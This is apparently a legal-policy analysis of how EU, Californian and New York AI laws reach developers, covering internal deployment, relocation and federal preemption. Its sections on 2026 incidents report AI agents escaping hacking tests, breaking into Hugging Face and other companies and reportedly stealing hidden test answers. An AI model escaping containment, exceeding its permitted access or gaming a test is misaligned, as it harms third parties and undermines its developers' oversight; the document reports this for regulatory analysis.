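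### Copyright rules for training abroad

A country's copyright law does not normally cover copying done elsewhere, which ended Getty's main claim against Stability AI. The Act addresses this problem in Article 53, which requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, says the duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe from lower copyright standards.

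Yew and colleagues nevertheless expect some firms to train outside the EU, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training there. If it does not, a developer could argue that a policy of complying with that law imposes no requirements on a training run in Oregon. Recital 106 is a good but not conclusive answer to this argument, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to add duties that the articles lack.

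The duty also gives copyright owners less than a British-style supply rule might. It requires the developer to have a policy, and the AI Office enforces this requirement. A photographer whose pictures a developer copied in Oregon can complain to the Office, but this part of the Act gives the photographer no right to damages.

### Meta's Llama models

A company can avoid rules tied to a market by keeping its product out of that market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. The timing suggests that privacy law influenced the decision more than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year. A month earlier, Meta had paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after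 Ireland's privacy regulator intervened.

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Its terms did not license the multimodal versions to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, though they could still use the text-only versions. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 with the same restriction, had no text-only version.

Meta's terms kept law-abiding European companies and researchers from building on models such as Llama 4. Europeans could still use the models through other companies' products, because the restriction did not apply to end users of those products. An American firm could build an app on Llama 4 and offer it in Paris, but a Parisian competitor could not lawfully build the same app. Copying the weights to a computer in the EU also broke Meta's terms, but anyone could do it, and Meta had little reason to sue.

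The exception for end users may also have weakened Meta's legal position. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that later builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. That company may know little about how the model was trained, so it would struggle to write the required documentation. Meta's terms expressly let Europeans use products containing its models, which is hard to describe as a clear exclusion, so Meta would probably remain the provider once such a product reached the EU. The question is not yet urgent, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

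A market rule often achieves its purpose when a company withholds a product. If a company does not offer unsafe hiring software in Europe, European applicants are safe from it. But withholding a model from Europe does not protect Europeans from cyberattacks. A criminal in another country can use a model sold only in the United States to attack a hospital in Lyon, and its developer would have no obligations under the Act's rules for models.

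### Output that arrives through a customer abroad

Yew and colleagues sort the ways of avoiding the Act into three tiers. A firm can arrange its business so that the Act does not apply at all, fit its product into an exemption, or fit it into a category with lighter duties. For example, a company might market a teaching product as a general-purpose model, because the Act classes educational systems as "high-risk" and imposes more duties on them. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Fines for the worst violations can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a firm has reason to avoid compliance costs while staying within the letter of the law.

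The output rule is the Act's main defence against moving a system abroad. Suppose a Dutch bank pays a firm in Singapore to score loan applicants. The firm runs its system in Singapore and sends back only the scores, so it has not placed the system on the EU market. The Act still applies to the firm because the bank uses the scores in the Netherlands. Recital 22 describes this kind of outsourcing and gives preventing circumvention as a reason for the rule.

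The study suggests that the firm could have an analyst in Singapore read each score and write a recommendation for the bank, then argue that only a human judgement had entered the EU. Ordinary software could also be the intermediary. In the study's example, AI models outside the EU label the speech, pictures and sound in a video. A simple program, also outside the EU, combines the labels into one tag, and European users search by that tag.

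These arguments are weaker than they look. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement under the GDPR, which restricts decisions about people made solely by automated means. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, said it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score was an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it, partly because people would otherwise lose the protection of the rule. A court could apply the same reasoning to the Singaporean analyst if she approves each score in a few seconds. If she interviews the applicants and often disagrees with the system, the firm's argument is much stronger. European regulators would have trouble finding out which she does.

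The output rule may also cover too much. Read literally, it applies to an American firm whose customer emails a summary written by the firm's AI system to Paris without the firm's knowledge. Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which would exclude this firm, but the article itself has no such condition.

Moving servers abroad does little to avoid the Act, although Yew and colleagues list it as a possible strategy. A Dutch company that uses an AI system professionally has duties wherever the system runs, and the output rule does not depend on server location either. In the precedent Yew and colleagues cite, Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover processing on its remote servers, but a court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state.

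A more serious gap is that the output rule does not mention general-purpose models. If a developer sells such a model only in the United States, and an American consultancy uses it to write reports for clients in Germany, the consultancy may have duties because the system's output reaches the EU. But the developer has none of the duties that apply to general-purpose models, even if training took 10^27 FLOP.

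Clearview's business shows that even a strict ban can do little without a link to the market. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, which is roughly what Clearview does. But the company has no customers in the EU, so the ban would apply only if somebody there used its results, for instance if police in Panama passed a match to police in Spain. Even then, the Act exempts foreign authorities that are cooperating with European police under suitable safeguards, and recital 22 adds that the exemption may cover companies working for them. Britain's Upper Tribunal refused to read a similar exemption for suppliers into the GDPR.

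### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model off the market by deploying it only internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Developers use such models for ordinary office work and, increasingly, to help design and train their successors. Pistillo considers it an open question how far the Act applies to internal deployment.

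The Act is clearer about systems than about models. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, so a developer whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased AI system may already have duties. If the same engineers were in San Francisco, those duties would normally apply only if someone used the system's output in the EU. The duties for the model inside the system apply only once the model is placed on the market, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not seem to have done that.

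Under Recital 97, duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission infers that the duties can apply to other internal uses. Its *General FAQ* applies them to models that a company uses for internal processes essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

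On this reading, a developer that sells a chatbot in Europe could owe duties for an unreleased model that writes most of the chatbot's code. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. She considers the question especially important because AI systems may come to create new versions of themselves, often through internal deployment.

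The Commission's inference has a logical weakness, because a recital describing when duties do not apply does not establish that they apply in every other case. The Act's definitions require a company to supply a model for distribution or use on the EU market, and using a model to write a chatbot's code does not supply that model. The meaning of "essential" is also unclear, since a developer could argue that its engineers would have written the same code without the model, only more slowly.

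Three provisions on research make the position harder for regulators:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer has created and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

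The first of these exemptions does not clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues compare it with the exemption for science in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. They expect that companies could label market-oriented work as research, and that the results could then end up in products. But the "sole purpose" condition is demanding. A model that the company also uses to answer sales emails, or plans to sell later, does not meet it.

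Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption in article 2(8) as covering only work done before a system is released, whether to customers or to the company's own staff. Pretraining and post-training would be exempt, but the Act could start to apply once staff began using the finished system. Apollo accepts that it is uncertain whether this holds for general-purpose models, because for them the Act mentions only placement on the market.

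### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. Two of them, including its flagship, Sol, exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The Next Web reported that the models did this to steal the hidden answers to the test. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that an "internal-only research model" had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident.

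Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had similarly broken into three companies' systems during a hacking test. The model had searched the internet for information and guessed login details, treating this as part of the test.

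Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not reported one incident. In May, OpenAI's models left a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Act required OpenAI to report this, as the Commission believes, then it must cover at least some accidents during testing.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

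These incidents came just as the Commission's powers took effect. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, question staff and order corrective measures, up to removing a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, covers practical details such as how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine.

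The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal enquiries. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for not answering.

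By mid-October the Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents of loss of control. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

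Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has a much better chance of collecting a fine from these companies than Greece or Italy had with Clearview, because both sell to European customers and want to continue.

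### Whether the Act covers the tests

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power here. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises his argument and the Commission's reply. An unnamed official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The official's example was Hugging Face, which has global operations and where the breach affected customers in the EU.

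Scannell has the stronger argument about putting into service. The Act defines this as supplying a system for first use, for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with an agent to break into its systems. The official's test also has little support in article 2, which does not mention effects on the EU market. Adopting it would base jurisdiction on effects instead of market supply without any change to the text. A country can punish a laboratory that lets a virus escape, but it would normally use a law about laboratories, and the AI Act is mostly a law about products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a similar point to Soares about the Act's reliance on concepts such as "placing on the market".

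The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data and check that it meets the rules. OpenAI's agent did break into a working company, but OpenAI was running a closed test that failed, so this exception probably does not apply.

The Commission has a stronger argument that does not depend on the escape. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU that fall under the rules on systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of them. If Sol was on sale in the EU when it took part in the breach, OpenAI had these duties for it, even during an internal test. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start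 of its large pretraining run. Some people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible violation as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The unreleased research model had the larger part in the breach. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run counts as the same model, before and after release. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it sells, the Commission can treat them as one model and apply the duties to both. If it came from a separate run and OpenAI never intended to sell it, the research exemptions fit it well. The case may therefore depend on whether the two models share a pretraining run, which has no bearing on how dangerous the breach was.

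In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that companies might not have to report future incidents. A developer that keeps its best model in-house could have fewer duties than a rival that sells a weaker one. AI companies have the most reason to keep a model in-house when it is unusually capable or hard to control.

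The Commission can also influence providers through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that they can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping these commitments. A company can avoid this scrutiny by not signing, but it must then show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

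Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its strongest remedies are designed for products. It can order a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but these orders don't affect a model that only the developer's staff in California use. Pandit notes that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify what else they can require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixes its safety problems.

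## California and New York: rules tied to the developer

California officials have more power than the European Commission over a model that a company keeps internal. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the state can demand their documents and sue them in a local court, even if they have never sold the model. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models that cover some of what developers do with their internal models.

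### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, contains the three definitions that decide who has duties:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.
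- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer has duties from the start of a training run if it intends the run to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The developer itself must use, or intend to use, that much computing, so a company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model does not normally become a frontier developer. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich group cannot avoid the rules for large developers by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that earns nothing. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue is not a large developer, however powerful its model.

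Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only some kinds of contribution count, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping the developer's control.

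Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce these risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties apply even if the company never releases the model. Lawyers still debate whether the EU's AI Act imposes comparable duties in that case.

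The penalties under SB 53 are low. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The penalty clause names only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework lowers the risk of a fine. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

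Unlike the AI Act, which lists the links to the EU that bring a company within its scope, SB 53 does not require the developer, its computers or its customers to be in California. Read literally, it would make the Chinese company Alibaba a large frontier developer as soon as Alibaba began a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP in Hangzhou.

California's courts would probably not read it that way. They apply their own version of the presumption that Clearview relied on in London, as the state's Supreme Court did in a 2011 case about Oracle's overtime pay. A court would therefore ask how much of the conduct took place in California. OpenAI's work in San Francisco would easily meet that test. If a Texas company sells a model to Californians, the state can probably require it to publish a report for them, but has a much weaker case for requiring it to disclose how staff in Austin use an unreleased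 model.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

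A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has suggested that the breach did a billion dollars of damage. The remaining possibility is that a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. This is harder to rule out because the agents had left OpenAI's testing environment.

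In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models it was testing, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

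Bonta did not have to show that OpenAI had put the research model on any market, whereas showing this is the European Commission's main difficulty with the same breach. His difficulty with SB 53 was that the incident was too small to fall within its material scope. A local headquarters also does not guarantee cooperation. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

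California has since moved towards stricter rules. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on companies that audit AI developers. One sets criteria for recognising independent verifiers, and the other requires a public registry of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). He had vetoed a tougher frontier AI bill in 2024.

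### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version copies most of SB 53, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports a few important differences.

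| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same |
| Required link to the state | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Internal use | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
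| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, so a developer with customers in New York is covered wherever it trained the model. The legislature did not define "developed" or "operating", or specify how small a part is enough, so one engineer who works on a training run from home in Brooklyn might bring the model within the law.

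The clause applies model by model. Suppose a company in San Francisco sells model A in New York and lets only its Californian staff use model B. New York's duties cover A but do not seem to cover B, even if B is far more capable, because nobody has developed, deployed or operated B in New York. If the company gives B to staff in its Manhattan office, B is operating partly in New York and the duties on internal use apply. A developer could avoid those duties by keeping its best models away from its New York employees, though this would hamper their work.

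"Operating" may also cover more than staff running a model in the state. If a company's agent ran on a server in Virginia and spent two days inside a New York hospital's network, New York could argue that the model was operating in the state. That reading would cover models that escape from a test elsewhere, which the AI Act does not clearly cover. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* paraphrases the word as "operated", which would suggest that the question is whether a person was running the model there.

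Section 1428 of New York's law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the developer's addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the developer must pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, so a missing name will be easy to spot. The GDPR's requirement to appoint a European representative has a similar purpose, and Clearview ignored it for years. New York's fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

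### How far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit to models in New York may help the law survive legal challenges. These include a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts infer this doctrine from the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce among the states.

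Companies used to argue that the clause also forbade state laws that in practice controlled business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* on 11 May 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small stalls. Because the state imports almost all of its pork, farmers in states such as Iowa would pay for most of the new barns. The producers relied on older cases in which the Court had struck down laws tying a state's beer or liquor prices to prices elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch wrote that those laws were invalid because they aimed to protect local interests from outside competition. The Court saw no general rule against state laws that affect behaviour elsewhere, as many ordinary ones do.

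The producers also argued that the burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with the law's benefits, a test from a 1970 case. They lost this argument five to four, and the justices in the majority gave different reasons. Six justices thought courts should keep weighing burdens against benefits in at least some such cases, so opponents of a state AI law can still use the argument. SB 53 and the RAISE Act should do well under this test. They mostly require companies to write documents, which costs far less than rebuilding barns, and preventing mass casualties is easier to count as a local benefit than the humane treatment of pigs in Iowa.

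A duty about internal use is harder to defend on the basis of *Ross*, because that case concerned a market trigger, the sale of pork in California. If California demanded reports from a Texan company about a model that nobody outside Texas used, there would be no sale in California to regulate. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices objected to an Illinois takeover law that could block share sales between people with no connection to Illinois, and the Court in *Ross* distinguished that case without overruling it. California's position is strong mainly because so much frontier development happens there. If the leading developers were in Austin, SB 53's duties on internal use would be open to serious challenge.

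### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws but has not yet done so, despite a year of attempts described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

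In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. The FTC's argument fits SB 53 poorly, since a company can publish a safety framework without breaking any federal consumer protection rule.

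By late November the task force had not won a court ruling that a state's AI law was invalid, but pressure on states may work without one. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled.

The leading bill in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft, published in June, would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's auditing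 laws.

The bill's effect on state laws depends on how it changes. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if the federal deadline were 15 days. This version will have a better chance in the House from January, when Democrats take control. SB 53 already gives way where Congress overrides it, and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under an equivalent federal scheme instead of its own.

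A federal law with similar duties would be stronger than either state's. It could apply to every company in the United States, so a developer could not escape it by moving from San Francisco to Austin, and it would avoid the objection that one state was regulating activity in others. But a federal law that displaced the states' duties and imposed few of its own would leave a much larger gap, because the federal government, which has the best access to most of the leading developers, would have little to enforce.

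### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine rules tied to the model with rules tied to the developer. Whether a company is covered depends on the computation used to develop its models, and how much it must do depends on its revenue. Its main duty is to have a framework that covers the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further by replacing the model threshold with their spending test.

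The strongest argument for rules tied to the developer is that a company's conduct can be dangerous before it has a finished model. The Hugging Face breach began with a decision about what agents could reach during a test. If someone steals an AI company's weights or research, no evaluation of a released model would reveal the harm. Bank regulators already work this way, looking at how a bank manages its risks overall rather than approving each loan.

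A company is also easier to keep track of than a training run. A developer that splits a run among four countries still has one set of accounts and one board, and its home government can ask for the total. A law based on spending would also cover a company that distils its strongest model into a smaller one. Under SB 53, such a company remains a frontier developer because of the stronger model, but its framework need not cover the distilled one, which is not a frontier model.

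A developer's size is only a rough guide to danger. A spending threshold set high enough to cover only the largest developers would probably have missed a company as small as DeepSeek was in January 2025. It could also cover a large retailer that spends heavily on AI to recommend products. A model threshold on its own ignores everything a company does with models below the threshold. Using both tests, as California and New York do, avoids burdening the retailer but still misses a small company with a very capable and cheaply trained model.

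Critics most often object that if a state's rules apply because a developer is located there, the developer can leave and take its jobs with it.

### Manus: from China to Singapore to Meta

Manus, which makes an AI agent, tried to leave China, whose government is much more determined than California's. Chinese entrepreneurs founded the company in 2022. In April 2025 Benchmark, a venture capital firm in California, led an investment of about $75 million in it. The US Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark whether this broke new limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which cover companies based in China or mostly owned by Chinese people. The Treasury had published no decision when Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July. Manus reportedly laid off most of its staff in China and moved about 40 engineers to Singapore.

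The move seemed to work. Manus reached annualised revenue of $100 million by 17 December, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion in a deal that closed at the end of the month, according to Caixin Global (2026). The sale should have ended American worries about Chinese ownership.

Chinese officials began reviewing the deal almost at once. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that in March 2026 they barred the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, then in China, from leaving the country. On 27 April an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The next day it was still unclear how Meta could reverse a purchase it had already completed (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2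 billion Meta-Manus deal*). *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the companies later unwound the deal.

The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project", not to a legal entity. It concludes that a Chinese company cannot escape review by moving its corporate seat if its core technology, founders or research are still tied to mainland China. In effect, China based its jurisdiction on the origin of the technology and the nationality of the founders, which did not change when the company registered in Singapore.

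The case is a warning to small companies, but it does not show that every government could do the same. China could hold the founders in the country, which an American state could not do over a merger. It may also have had influence over Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. If the buyer had been a Singaporean firm with no business in China and the founders had stayed abroad, China would have had much less leverage.

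Manus was also easy to move. It built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it had no frontier training runs and needed no large cluster of chips. Most of what mattered could move to Singapore with 40 people and their laptops. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI company that doesn't train frontier models can relocate within weeks, but much weaker evidence that a frontier developer could.

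### What keeps a large developer in place

A company can move its headquarters more easily than its operations. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move theirs from California to Texas in protest at a state law, but SpaceX went on building rockets near Los Angeles. A similar move by an AI developer would do little to free it from California's or New York's rules. New York's law does not mention headquarters, so the developer would also have to leave the New York market to escape it. California could still regulate any work the developer kept in San Francisco.

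Moving that work means moving the researchers who do it. Frontier developers employ hundreds or thousands of them, many around San Francisco, close to rival laboratories. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who did not want to move to Texas or Singapore could quickly take a job at a rival. For a company whose main advantage is its staff, losing researchers is probably the most damaging part of leaving the state.

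Leaving the country would be even harder. A developer that reincorporated in Singapore would probably keep renting from American cloud companies, which would leave it within reach of American orders. It would also need American chips, for which the United States could require a licence. Its investors are largely American, and the US government can review and block a sale to foreign owners on security grounds, much as China did with Manus.

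American tax law already covers companies that move abroad mainly on paper. If an American company comes under a new foreign parent but the same shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of that parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company, unless the group does substantial business in its new home. A legislature could define an AI developer's nationality in a similar way, so that such a move did not end its duties.

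Under a rule based only on a developer's location, a developer could move to Singapore and still serve Californians over the internet with little loss, so wanting to keep those customers would not make it stay. To escape a law that applies to developers serving the state's market, it would have to give them up. New York's clause uses both location and market, so a developer has less to gain from moving.

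SB 53 is a poor guide to how developers would react to strict rules. Anthropic supported the bill, while two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to add rules to the law in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Few companies would relocate to avoid paperwork they already do and a fine of $1 million. They would have much more reason to move if a law made them wait for approval before each large training run.

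Even then, a developer might set up a subsidiary in another country to train and test its most powerful models, with its own staff and rented chips, while the parent stayed in San Francisco. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but does not treat affiliates as a single developer. California could argue that the parent was a frontier developer because it had "initiated the training", but it would need evidence of who ordered and paid for the run. If the subsidiary had its own managers and budget, the attorney general might face the same problem as Getty, which had to prove from outside the company where the work took place.

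## Which basis for jurisdiction closes which gap

In most of these cases, the law depended on one connecting factor that the company did not have. British copyright law covered copying in the UK, but Stability's computers were in the United States. American export controls covered shipping a chip, so a Chinese developer could rent one in Malaysia. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the European market, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

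OpenAI had less success with this defence in Ontario and Delhi because judges there accepted other links to the country. Judges can read similar statutes differently, so a gap may exist in one country but not in another.

Four European regulators decided that the GDPR covered Clearview and fined the company, but none of them could collect. Lawmakers cannot close this gap in enforcement by adding a connecting factor, because a broader law gives their officials no new powers abroad. Adding a connecting factor can close a gap in a law's reach, as it did when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licences to data centres that rent out chips.

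Changing the basis for jurisdiction would not have closed every gap. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, but the state's frontier law did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach, because officials judged the incident too small.

### Seven gaps and four kinds of rule

The table shows what would happen if the country with the gap adopted each kind of rule. "Home country" means the country where the developer is based.

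| Gap | Compute-based | Developer-based | Effects-based | Market trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers elsewhere | Only if the company depends on the country's computers or chips | Only in the home country | Yes | No |
| Training elsewhere | Only for the country of the cloud operator or chip maker | Only in the home country | Depends on the statute | Yes, as a condition of sale |
| No local presence | Only if the country controls something the company needs | No | Applies, but hard to enforce | Partly, by restricting sales |
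| Internal use only | Yes, if the country has power over the computers | Only in the home country | Only once the model affects outsiders | Mostly no |
| Relocation | Yes, if the developer still needs the same chips or cloud | Weak | Yes | Yes, while the developer sells there |
| Downloaded weights | No, once people have copies | Only before release | Only against users the country can find | Covers publication, not later copies |
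| Harm where nothing is sold | Sometimes, by stopping the computation | Only in the home country | Yes, usually after the harm | No |

Clearview had customers only outside the UK when the ICO fined it. Nobody showed that it had servers in the UK, so a rule based on the location of computers would not have helped. A developer-based rule would have given jurisdiction only to the United States, where Clearview is incorporated. The GDPR's market trigger did not apply because Clearview offered nothing to people in the UK. The ICO has succeeded so far with the GDPR's rule on monitoring, which is a form of effects-based jurisdiction.

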